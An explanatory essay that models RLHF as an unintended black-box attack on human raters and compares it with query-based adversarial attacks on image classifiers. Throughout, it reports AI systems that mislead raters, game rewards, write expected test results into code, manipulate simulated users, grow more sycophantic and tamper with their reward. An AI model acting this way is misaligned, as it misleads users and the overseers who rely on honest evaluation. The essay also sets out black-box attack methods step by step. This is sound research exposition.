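# Reinforcement learning on human ratings as an unintended black-box attack on the raters

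## How training on human ratings works and what a query-based attack is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers use it where they can recognise good work but cannot write down a rule for it, as with a helpful answer to a question. The people who judge the outputs, including paid annotators and ordinary users who click a feedback button, are called raters. Approval means the judgment a rater actually gives, so an output can win approval without deserving it. During training, the model produces many outputs, and the kinds that raters approve become more likely. This is close to how an outsider tries to fool a computer system they cannot see inside.

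Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and players of Atari games by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which they preferred. OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes an early example of behavior that misled raters. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but it settled between the camera and the ball, where it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters saw the scene from a single angle, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such anecdotes, and from that angle the two situations looked alike. The team fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth, and the post mentions no change to the learning algorithm. The evidence is thin, since OpenAI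 offered only a short description and an animation, with no count of ratings or of runs that went wrong. But the case is unusually clear, because a second camera would have shown that the hand held nothing.

### The training loop

Language models are trained in much the same way. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) adapted the method to large language models, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied it to GPT-3 with a team of 40 contractors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) still presents that pipeline as the standard one.

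Training on human ratings starts with a model that can already write. Developers have trained it on a large body of text and then, usually, on good answers that people wrote as demonstrations. This model is called the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution $\pi(y\mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The policy starts out identical to the reference policy.

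Because the policy is probabilistic, the same prompt can yield different responses. The developers sample a few and ask a rater to pick the best. Ziegler's team showed four at a time so that raters could judge several responses after reading the prompt once. They asked for choices because people in early trials struggled to give consistent numerical scores. The choices are noisy too. On four-way comparisons, where guessing would produce 25% agreement, Ziegler and colleagues agreed among themselves about 60% of the time. They agreed with their hired raters 38% of the time when judging the sentiment of a text and 46% when judging summaries.

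A reward model turns these choices into a score. It is usually a copy of a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. Developers fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the rater prefers $y_1$, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it a 95% chance. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle. Developers fit the model by making the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$ over all the recorded pairs. In each pair, $y_w$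 is the response the rater chose and $y_l$ is the other one. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score leaves them unchanged.

This fitting method handles careless raters much better than consistently mistaken ones. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people slip even when the difference is obvious, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%. Random slips average out over many comparisons. But if a rater always mistakes a hovering hand for a grasping one, the error forms a regular pattern in the data, and the reward model that best fits the data will score hovering as highly as grasping.

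Then comes the change to the policy itself. The developers sample fresh responses, run them through the reward model, and adjust the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The classic algorithm for this is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each adjustment small. Raters need take no part at this stage: the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for it carried no human labels at all. The quantity to maximise is

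$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the distribution of prompts. The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy, and the constant $\beta$ sets its strength. KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the responses that the policy now gives, in units called nats. A response that has become 100 times as likely as it was under the reference policy therefore costs about $4.6\beta$. The main reason for the penalty is that a reward model is only reliable on text like the text its raters saw. It also preserves some variety, and in the 2019 experiments on writing style it kept the text coherent, though it restrains the distribution as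 a whole and sets no fixed limit on how far any single response may change.

The policy that maximises $J$ has an exact form, which Liu and colleagues write out:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Ideal training thus takes every response the reference policy could already give and multiplies its probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that two responses were equally likely at the start. If the reward model scores one of them half a point higher, the ideal policy gives that one about 148 times as often ($e^5$). A modest but steady error in the score can become a large change in behaviour. PPO only approximates this ideal. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler alternative, uses the same equation to fit the policy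 straight to the recorded comparisons. It does away with the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption.

Developers can then repeat the cycle by sending the updated policy's responses back to the raters. Christiano's team got poor results when they collected ratings only at the start of training.

### Correctness, approval and score

People easily confuse three quantities when they talk about "reward". *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives each its own symbol.

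Verified correctness ($R^*$) is whether an output is right according to a check that does not depend on the rater, such as a full set of tests for a program or the judgment of several experts with no time limit. Human approval ($R^{\text{human}}$) is the rater's verdict, typically that of one person with limited time. The reward-model score ($R^{\text{train}}$) is an automatic prediction of approval, and in the standard pipeline it is the only one of the three used in the policy update. Raters take shortcuts and overlook subtle errors, so a reward model trained on their judgments picks up the same weaknesses.

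For the robot hand, correctness is whether the fingers hold the ball, which the simulator could determine from the objects' positions. Approval is whether the rater concludes from the clip that they do, and the score is the reward model's estimate of that conclusion.

An output can therefore get an undeserved high score in two ways. The reward model may have mispredicted the raters, who would reject the output if they saw it, or it may have predicted them perfectly when they are wrong. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) mentions both possibilities and puts the robot hand under errors in the human feedback. More ratings will correct a reward model that has generalised badly, but they would not have helped with the hand if they came from the same camera angle. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies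 and colleagues, 2023) explains that when raters see only part of the situation, what they see may not determine whether an output is good, and a reward model fitted to their answers then cannot learn which outputs are good. An exploit is a kind of output that takes advantage of such a gap, raising approval without a matching rise in correctness or quality.

Asking the same raters to evaluate the finished model will not expose this sort of exploit. Ziegler's team called that practice "perilous" because it shows only that training has succeeded in fitting the raters' judgments. Raters preferred the team's summarisation models to reference summaries written by people, yet the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, and raters did not prefer the results to a crude baseline that copies the first three sentences. The researchers suspected that some raters were checking for copied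 text as a quick test of accuracy. This case is less clear-cut than the hand, because copied sentences usually are accurate and some of the raters' approval was deserved.

### Attacks that use only a system's answers

Security researchers developed much of their vocabulary for finding inputs on which a system errs by studying image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong, such as a photograph of a cat that any person still sees as a cat but the classifier now labels "bus". *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) defines the attacker's task as follows. Given an image $x$, a target label and a bound $\epsilon$, the attacker must find an image $x'$ that receives the target label while every pixel value stays within $\epsilon$ of the original.

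The attacker's search method depends on how much access they have to the classifier. With white-box access, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its parameters, and can calculate the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to make "bus" more probable. One well-known method takes a single step along the gradient, and stronger ones take many. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit pictures and read the answers, and each submission is called a query. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, considers black-box attacks the most practical kind because they need only the interface that ordinary users have.

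Some systems return a score with each answer. Google Cloud Vision, for instance, gave confidence scores for a number of likely labels. An attacker who gets scores can estimate the gradient from outside by adding random noise to the cat picture many times over and recording the score for "bus" each time. In symbols, with $F$ the score, $\delta_i$ the $i$-th of $n$ random noise patterns and $s$ the size of the noise,

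$$\nabla F(x)\approx\frac{1}{s\,n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F(x+s\,\delta_i)\,\delta_i$$

Noise patterns that raised the score get more weight in the sum, so the sum points roughly toward higher scores. The attacker changes the picture slightly in that direction and repeats the process.

A hard-label query returns only the decision. Google Photos, for example, labeled users' pictures without giving any scores. The attacker then learns nothing from small changes to the cat picture, because the label stays "cat". Ilyas and colleagues therefore started with a picture that already had the target label. In the example, the attacker takes a picture of a bus and gradually blends in the cat, keeping only changes that leave the label as "bus". To measure how robust the label is, the attacker adds random noise and counts how often the label stays the same, then uses that count in place of the missing score.

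Every answer takes time or money to get, and the number of answers an attacker can obtain is the query budget. Clarifai, a company that sold a detector of indecent images, charged at least 2.40 US dollars per thousand queries after the first 2,500, so a million queries cost about 2,400 dollars. Attackers need far fewer queries if they can see the model's scores. Against a standard classifier, attacks that forced a particular wrong label took a median of 11,550 queries with full scores and about 2.7 million with only the top label. NIST says recent black-box methods typically need under 1,000 queries, though not necessarily for a task this hard.

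An attacker with a limited number of queries can develop most of the attack on a surrogate, a copy or imitation of the target. The attacker sends some pictures to the target, trains a private network on the labels it returns, and then attacks that network with white-box methods, which require no further queries to the target. If the altered cat picture also fools the original classifier, the exploit has transferred. Transfer is far from certain, and Ilyas's team noted that it fails more often when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. NIST links successful transfer to the partly overlapping boundaries between labels that different models learn when trained on similar tasks.

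In the attack described here, the raters are the target and no one intends the attack. Malicious annotators who poison the ratings, for example by approving harmful behaviour whenever a trigger phrase appears, are a different problem, which Casper and colleagues treat separately.

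## The argument that approval training searches for rater errors

Four premises support the claim that training on approval works like an attack on the raters:

1. Raters approve some outputs more than those outputs deserve.
2. The policy sometimes produces such outputs.
3. Each update raises the probability of whatever raters approve, whatever their reason for approving it.
4. What the policy learns on one prompt carries over to other prompts.

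If all four premises are true, training amplifies exploits. The policy doesn't have to model the rater or aim to deceive anyone, just as the attacker with the cat picture doesn't have to know how the classifier works. The premises don't determine how far exploits will spread, because good answers also win approval and compete with them.

Versions of this worry predate the comparison with query-based attacks. In 2018 the computer scientist Wei Dai pointed out that machine learning systems go wrong on adversarial examples and in unfamiliar situations, and he saw no reason to think human values were more robust. An AI that sincerely tried to work out what people most want could end up searching for adversarial examples to their values, and might find moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. One researcher objected that people can reason explicitly and notice when something is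 off. Dai answered that intuition and reasoning sometimes err in the same direction, and that a safeguard that often works against human manipulators would probably fail under heavier optimisation. A rater with a few minutes per answer also has less time to reason explicitly.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that in RLHF, exploiting whatever supplies the feedback is part of the training objective. The "adversary" may just be the ordinary algorithm that adjusts the model's weights. The paper focuses on reward models but adds that the policy may simply learn to trick the human. Most of its evidence concerns machines. FAR.AI researchers had trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and it beat KataGo 97% of the time. The paper suggests that people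 might have similar weaknesses, which are harder to find because experiments on people are expensive.

### Errors for training to find

The robot hand that hovered in front of the ball won approval it did not deserve, so the first premise holds in at least some cases. Developers also collect ratings on summaries, programs and factual answers, which can be wrong however much a rater likes them. But the argument is limited, because on many prompts approval is arguably the only standard. If someone asks for a birthday poem and loves the one they get, it makes little sense to call their approval a mistake. This is a bigger problem for Dai's version, since it is hard to say what independent check could show that a person's values had misled them.

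The second premise is more vulnerable, because training can only amplify what the policy produces. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated policy that chooses among 16 actions on each of 512 prompts. A trait that correlates with reward becomes more common during training, but it cannot do so if none of the available actions shows it. So a policy may never happen to produce an elaborate deception, and a later section calculates the odds.

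Many exploits take no ingenuity, though. People often agree with each other's mistakes and state wrong answers confidently, and a model trained on their writing will do the same. The available exploits also change during training. Liu and colleagues note that an optimised policy may favour outputs that were rare or absent in the original ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to get good feedback by manipulation and deception, even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable. Because the researchers built the vulnerability into the simulation, the result shows that training can find an existing weakness, but it doesn't measure how common such weaknesses are in people.

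### The estimator that attacks and training share

The third premise comes from the way training calculates its updates. Let $F(y)$ be the approval that an output $y$ receives, and let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability of that output, which depends on some adjustable numbers $\theta$. Average approval is then $\sum_y F(y)\,\pi_\theta(y)$. To raise it, the developers need its gradient with respect to $\theta$. Since $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$,

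$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[F(y)]=\sum_y F(y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,F(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)=\mathbb{E}\big[F(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The final expression is an average over outputs, so the developers can estimate it by sampling. They draw some outputs, obtain $F$ for each, and shift $\theta$ to make each output more probable in proportion to its $F$. They don't need to differentiate $F$ or know how it works, so it can be a reward model, a commercial image classifier or a person pressing a button.

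In reinforcement learning this estimate is called the policy gradient, and PPO is a refinement of it. The outputs are the model's responses and $\theta$ is its weights.

The attack on the image classifier uses the same estimate. There the outputs are noisy copies of the cat picture, $z=x+s\delta$, and the adjustable numbers are the pixels of the central picture $x$. For Gaussian noise, $\nabla_x\log\pi(z\mid x)=(z-x)/s^2=\delta/s$. Substituting this into the general formula gives

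$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}[F(z)]=\frac{1}{s}\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(x+s\delta)\,\delta\big]$$

which is the sum over noise patterns that the attacker computes. Researchers call this method natural evolution strategies.

The attack grew out of work on training. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) used evolution strategies to train simulated robots and Atari players. They compared the gradient formulas for evolution strategies and policy gradients and concluded that the methods are quite similar. A policy gradient adds randomness to the choice of actions, while an evolution strategy adds it to the parameters. Later that year, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) used the method to attack image classifiers in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*. In their 2018 paper, Ilyas and colleagues say they used the version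 from Salimans's team.

The two processes share an estimator but are not equivalent. The attacker adjusts a single picture and stops once it fools the classifier, whereas training adjusts weights that affect the answers to every prompt. Training also usually takes $F$ from a reward model, so it reaches the raters only indirectly. But the derivation does show that both methods move toward higher $F$ using only samples and their scores. The calculation is the same whether $F$ is high because the answer is good or because a rater made a mistake.

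### Approval for any reason

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested how far a trait can spread when evaluators do not want it. They prepared a language model to answer prompts containing "can you" in two ways. Its good answers kept mentioning AI, whether or not it was relevant, and its poor answers did not mention it. GPT-4.1, another language model, ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness in place of human raters. When two answers differed in little except whether they mentioned AI, GPT-4.1 chose the one that did not 79% of the time. Yet the reward model fitted to its rankings scored the answer that mentioned AI higher in 77% of such pairs. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%.

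The rankings recorded which answer won but not why. A survey of human raters produced the same lopsided labels. Raters preferred an answer with the keyword to one without it in 36% of the sampled pairs, and preferred the answer without it in only 1.3%. When Hahm's team made answers with and without the keyword equally good, the keyword no longer spread. The team had created the link between quality and keyword themselves, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but not how often such links arise on their own.

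Soubki and colleagues got a similar effect from a reward that contained no errors. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only right answers, and added a hint to each question, such as "Another person suggested D." When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in a later test. When they were right 25% of the time or less, which is no better than chance with four options, the hints had almost no effect by the end of training. In the first case, following the hint led to the right answer often enough for training to reinforce it, so better raters would not have prevented the effect.

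Stated strictly, though, the third premise is too simple. Approval alone does not make an output more probable; it has to win more approval than the policy's average output. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) analyses a learner that chooses among a fixed set of actions. To a first approximation, each step changes the probability of action $a$ by

$$\Delta\pi_a\approx\alpha\,\pi_a\Big(F_a-\sum_b\pi_b F_b\Big)$$

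where $\alpha$ is the size of the step and the sum is the current average. Biologists know this as the replicator equation, which describes how a gene or strategy spreads when it does better than the rest of the population. An exploit therefore grows only while it beats the average. A developer could reasonably hope that good answers will push the average up until exploits start to shrink, and a small calculation shows when that hope is justified.

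### A worked example

Suppose a policy gives three kinds of answer to one type of question. Half its answers are correct, and raters approve those 80% of the time. Another 40% contain obvious errors, and raters approve those 20% of the time. The remaining 10% contain convincing errors, and raters approve those 70% of the time.

As before, ideal training reweights each share by $e^{F/\beta}$. If the score is the approval rate and $\beta$ is 0.2, the factors are $e^{4}\approx 54.6$ for correct answers, $e^{1}\approx 2.7$ for obvious errors and $e^{3.5}\approx 33.1$ for convincing errors.

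| Kind of answer | Approval | Share at start | Share after training | Start, no correct answers | After training, no correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 50% | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Obvious error | 20% | 40% | 3% | 80% | 25% |
| Convincing error | 70% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 75% |

By most standards the training has worked, since correct answers have risen from 50% to 86%. But the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters approve, has risen from 30% to about 58%. Training has removed a larger share of the obvious errors than of the convincing ones, so most of the errors that remain are the kind that raters miss.

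Which of these figures matters more depends on how people use the model. Someone who accepts whatever looks right is better off, because approved errors have fallen from 15% of all answers to 8%. But someone who relies on their own judgment to catch mistakes now catches a smaller share of them.

Further training helps in this example. Convincing errors grow at first because their 70% approval is above the starting average of 55%. Their share peaks at just under 12%, when average approval reaches 70%, and then falls. With a much weaker penalty for drift ($\beta = 0.05$), correct answers reach 97% and convincing errors drop below 3%.

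The outcome reverses if the best exploit wins more approval than correct answers do. If raters approve convincing errors 90% of the time and everything else stays the same, correct answers still rise to 73% with $\beta$ at 0.2. With $\beta$ at 0.05, they fall to 40%, and convincing errors make up nearly all the rest. A developer who stopped at 0.2 would see a clear improvement, but continuing to 0.05 would make the model worse than it was at the start, even though approval would have risen the whole time.

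The result is different if raters again approve 70% of convincing errors but the questions are too hard for the policy to ever answer correctly. Its answers initially contain obvious errors 80% of the time and convincing ones 20% of the time. The same training shifts these shares to 25% and 75%, raising approval from 30% to 58% while correctness stays at zero. The policy can learn only the exploit because the samples contain nothing else for training to reinforce.

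Experiments with automatic scoring show a similar pattern. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test bed for studying how models learn to cheat on automatically checked tasks, recorded true performance alongside the score used in training. Two of the models that learned to cheat began cheating as their true performance levelled off, and two others began as it dropped. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on text games with loopholes, and most of them exploited the loopholes more often as the games got harder. Both experiments support the general point that exploits become more common when honest success is rare, though neither involved human raters.

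### When training amplifies sycophancy

Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief, is an exploit that needs very little skill. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the exact condition under which ideal training makes it more common. For a prompt that expresses a false belief, let $p$ be the probability that the reference policy endorses it. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the endorsing responses that the reference policy gives, and $m_0$ the same average over all its other responses. In the notation of the training objective,

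$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi^*}(\text{endorse})-\Pr\nolimits_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(\text{endorse})=\frac{p\,(1-p)}{Z(x)}\,\big(m_1-m_0\big)$$

Sycophancy on that prompt rises if $m_1>m_0$ and falls if $m_1<m_0$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the reference policy almost never endorses the belief, so a model that reliably states the facts correctly has little sycophancy for training to amplify.

Under weak optimisation, the condition reduces to endorsing responses having a higher average score than correcting ones. Under stronger optimisation, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores. A few endorsing responses with exceptional scores can then satisfy the condition, even if correcting responses have the higher average.

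The same formula applies to any trait that a response either has or lacks. In the worked example, the average factor is 33.1 for convincing errors and 31.5 for all other responses, so the share of convincing errors rises from 10% to 10.4%. Soubki and colleagues prove a matching result for single updates. If a trait belongs to the output itself, its average level changes by the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the update multiplies each output's probability. This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection.

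Shapira's team then traced the scores back to how raters choose between a response that endorses the false belief and one that corrects it. Their measure is the log-odds that raters prefer the endorsing response, averaged over all such pairs. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, endorsing responses get the higher average score exactly when this measure is positive.

The reward model can favour correction even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose that raters prefer the endorsing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and only 1% of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds is about −0.09, so the reward model would slightly favour correction. A strong dislike of the worst flattery can therefore offset a mild general preference for it. The researchers conjecture that the bias toward agreement is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the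 answers, because someone with a false belief will tend to prefer the answer that shares it.

They tested how often the condition holds in practice by taking factual questions and adding either a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Drawing more responses made the chosen one sycophantic more often on the prompts where endorsement scored higher, and less often on the others.

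So on most of these prompts, optimisation pushed toward the truth. The 30–40% figure is only a rough guide to what training would do, because the team instructed a model to write the endorsing and correcting responses, which may differ from what a policy would produce without that instruction. The theory assumes unlimited ratings and a policy that reaches the exact optimum.

### From one prompt to another

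A training run may sample only a handful of responses to each prompt. Soubki and colleagues drew eight per question, while the attacker on the image classifier sent thousands of queries about a single picture. If nothing carried over between prompts, training would be unlikely to find what fools a rater on any one of them. The comparison is plausible because, under the fourth premise, what the model learns from one prompt adds to what it learns from thousands of others.

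Honest skills also carry over to other questions, and may do so better than exploits. A habit of checking arithmetic helps on every calculation, whereas a trick that fools a rater on one question could depend on details of that question and fail on others.

Some exploits do spread, however. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a model to game programming tasks, for example by writing the expected test results into the code. Its rate of sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although it received no reward for sycophancy. The researchers also rewarded the model for evading a detector of exploits, which ordinary RLHF does not do, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment without that added reward, in which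 models went through a series of tasks that were progressively easier to exploit. Success at the milder forms of gaming made later exploitation more likely, and in some cases the models tampered with the reward itself without having practised doing so.

*Countdown-Code* also found that cheating carried over to programming problems outside the training tasks, though all the models cheated less on a harder set of problems than on an easier one. On the text games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, greater difficulty made most models cheat more. The two results are compatible if difficulty has opposing effects. A harder task leaves fewer honest successes for training to reward, but it can also make cheating harder.

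## Pairwise comparisons as one-bit queries to a rater

In the derivation of the training update, approval was a number, $F(y)$, but raters seldom give one. They usually pick the better of two responses, so each judgment works like a hard-label query. Attackers of image classifiers often get equally little information and can still succeed, though the early methods needed an enormous number of queries.

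### Attacks that see only decisions

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, the first method of this kind to work on large image classifiers. As in the label-only attack described earlier, the attacker starts with a picture of a bus and moves it toward the cat picture in small steps:

1. Add a small random change to the current picture, adjusted so that the picture stays exactly as far from the cat as before.
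2. Query the classifier. If the label is no longer "bus", discard the change and draw another.
3. If the label is still "bus", move the picture slightly closer to the cat and query again. Keep the move only if the label survives.

The attacker adjusts the size of the sideways changes based on how often they preserve the label. If the boundary of the "bus" region is roughly flat at that scale, about half of the changes should preserve it. If far fewer do, the attacker makes the changes smaller. The attack ends when the steps toward the cat have shrunk to almost nothing. The attacker can measure progress without any queries by computing the distance to the cat picture.

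On a standard classifier, the Boundary Attack found changes about as small as those found by white-box attacks, but it used about 1.2 million queries per image, while one white-box method needed 7 queries and 37 gradient calculations. Rougher results took far fewer queries. In one example, after about 10,000 queries, a picture that the classifier still labeled "Dalmatian" looked clearly like a cat to people. The attack also defeated a defence that makes a classifier's gradients useless to an attacker. An attacker can't get gradients from a human rater either, but that alone does not protect the rater from a search that doesn't use them.

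The label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues replaces the missing score with the share of noisy copies that keep the label. Let $R(x)$ be 1 if the classifier labels picture $x$ "bus" and 0 otherwise. For $n$ random noise patterns $\delta_i$ of size $\mu$, that share is

$$\hat S(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}R(x+\mu\,\delta_i)$$

A picture well inside the "bus" region keeps its label under nearly any noise, while a picture on the edge loses it about half the time. If $\hat S$ rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the picture has probably moved away from the edge, even though its label was "bus" throughout. The attack takes many queries because every noisy picture in the gradient estimate needs its own batch of noisy copies.

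| What each query returns | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Losing the last remaining score made the attack about 54 times as expensive.

### How far the cost has fallen

Attackers who will accept any wrong label now need very few queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that fooled a standard classifier on every test image, with a median of 39 queries and a mean of 180, using the same maximum change per pixel as Ilyas's team. Against four commercial services, including Google Cloud Vision, the attack succeeded on 75% to 100% of images with a median of just over 20 queries.

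These numbers do not directly replace the 2.7 million, because Ilyas's team had to force a particular wrong label, which is still much harder. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) forced the chosen label on 40.2% of images within 5,000 queries, or 77.4% when the attacker had 30 example pictures of the target category instead of one, but it allowed pixel changes four times as large. A rater choosing between two responses has only one wrong answer available, so causing any error is the same as causing a particular one.

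Much of the reduction in queries comes from narrowing the search. Shukla, Sahu and colleagues (2021), in *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, needed fewer than 1,000 queries because they searched over simple patterns. In one example they adjusted 972 numbers instead of about 150,000 pixel values. Swaminathan and Akgün (2025), in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, preserved the outlines in the target picture and blended the rest toward the original. Their method closed 60% of the distance in 251 queries on average, compared with 845 for the next best method, though a picture at that stage may still look altered.

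A language model starts with a similar advantage. Its reference policy already writes fluent, relevant text, so training only has to search among answers that a rater might plausibly accept, which are a tiny fraction of all possible strings.

An attack's success also depends on its target. Within 1,000 queries, the attack by Liu, Zhang and colleagues fooled the standard classifier on more than 95% of images, but fooled a classifier trained to resist such attacks on only about half. People could be easier or harder to fool than either classifier, so none of these query counts is an estimate of how many queries it would take to fool a rater.

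Some attackers now build comparisons out of labels. In *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024), the attacker applies two candidate patterns of change separately to the same picture, at the same strength. If both fool the classifier, the attacker lowers the strength, and if neither does, the attacker raises it. Once only one pattern works, the attacker knows it is the better one. This takes about four queries on average, whereas a rater gives a comparison in a single answer.

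### What a comparison is worth

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that a label usually changes only near the boundary between categories, so a label-only search has to stay near it. Comparisons don't have this limitation, because a rater can compare any two responses, including two excellent ones or two terrible ones. The jump to 2.7 million queries therefore probably overstates what training loses by collecting choices instead of scores.

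*Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) showed that a search using only yes-or-no comparisons can converge at the same rate as one using noisy scores, and suggested comparisons by people as an application. *Explicit and Non-asymptotic Query Complexities of Rank-Based Zeroth-order Algorithm* (Ye, 2025) proved a similar result for rankings. Ye's algorithm tries many random changes, averages those that rank in the best quarter, subtracts the average of those in the worst quarter, and steps in the resulting direction. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback* (2023) applied a related method to human rankings to improve images from Stable Diffusion.

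These theorems assume that quality varies smoothly. Even when two methods have equal rates, one may need several times as many queries as the other. Ye also assumes that the same random disturbance affects every candidate in a ranking, as if one rater judged them all in the same mood.

A single comparison carries at most one bit, the information in a yes-or-no answer when both outcomes are equally likely. The choice among four responses that Ziegler's team used can carry up to two. Noise reduces the amount. If the better response wins with probability $p$, and either response was equally likely to be the better one, a comparison carries

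$$1-H(p)=1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits about which is better. At $p=0.7$ that is about 0.12 bits.

Statisticians ask a related question: how many comparisons does it take to detect a preference? A common standard allows a 5% chance of announcing a preference when there is none, and requires an 80% chance of finding one that exists. The number needed is roughly

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

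| How often the better response wins | Bits per comparison | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.007 | 780 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 190 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 47 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 10 |

Halving a small margin of preference roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. An exploit that sways raters only slightly therefore takes many comparisons to detect, both for the training process and for a developer looking for it.

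Suppose that raters prefer a confident tone 55% of the time, other things being equal. The evidence for this preference can come from 780 pairs on unrelated topics, rather than one pair shown 780 times, as long as one response in each pair sounds more confident. Real training runs collect many times that number of comparisons. Training also fits whatever patterns the data contain, including those too weak for a developer to confirm as statistically significant.

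### How noise reveals the size of a preference

Rater noise makes each comparison less informative about which response is better, but it can also reveal how much better it is. Suppose a wrong answer scores three points below a correct one on the Bradley–Terry scale. A perfectly consistent rater would reject it every time, even if the policy learned to write it more persuasively and narrowed the gap to two points, so the comparisons would show no progress.

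With Bradley–Terry noise, the wrong answer wins about 5% of comparisons at first and about 12% after the improvement. It takes roughly 230 comparisons of each version to detect that difference by the same statistical standard. The change is visible all the same, and training can reinforce it. Averaging a rater's inconsistent choices thus does the same work as averaging the classifier's decisions over noisy pictures. The score gap follows from the win rate:

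$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is now the probability that $y_1$ wins. A 55% win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.2 points and a 70% win rate to about 0.85. Fitting a reward model performs this conversion automatically.

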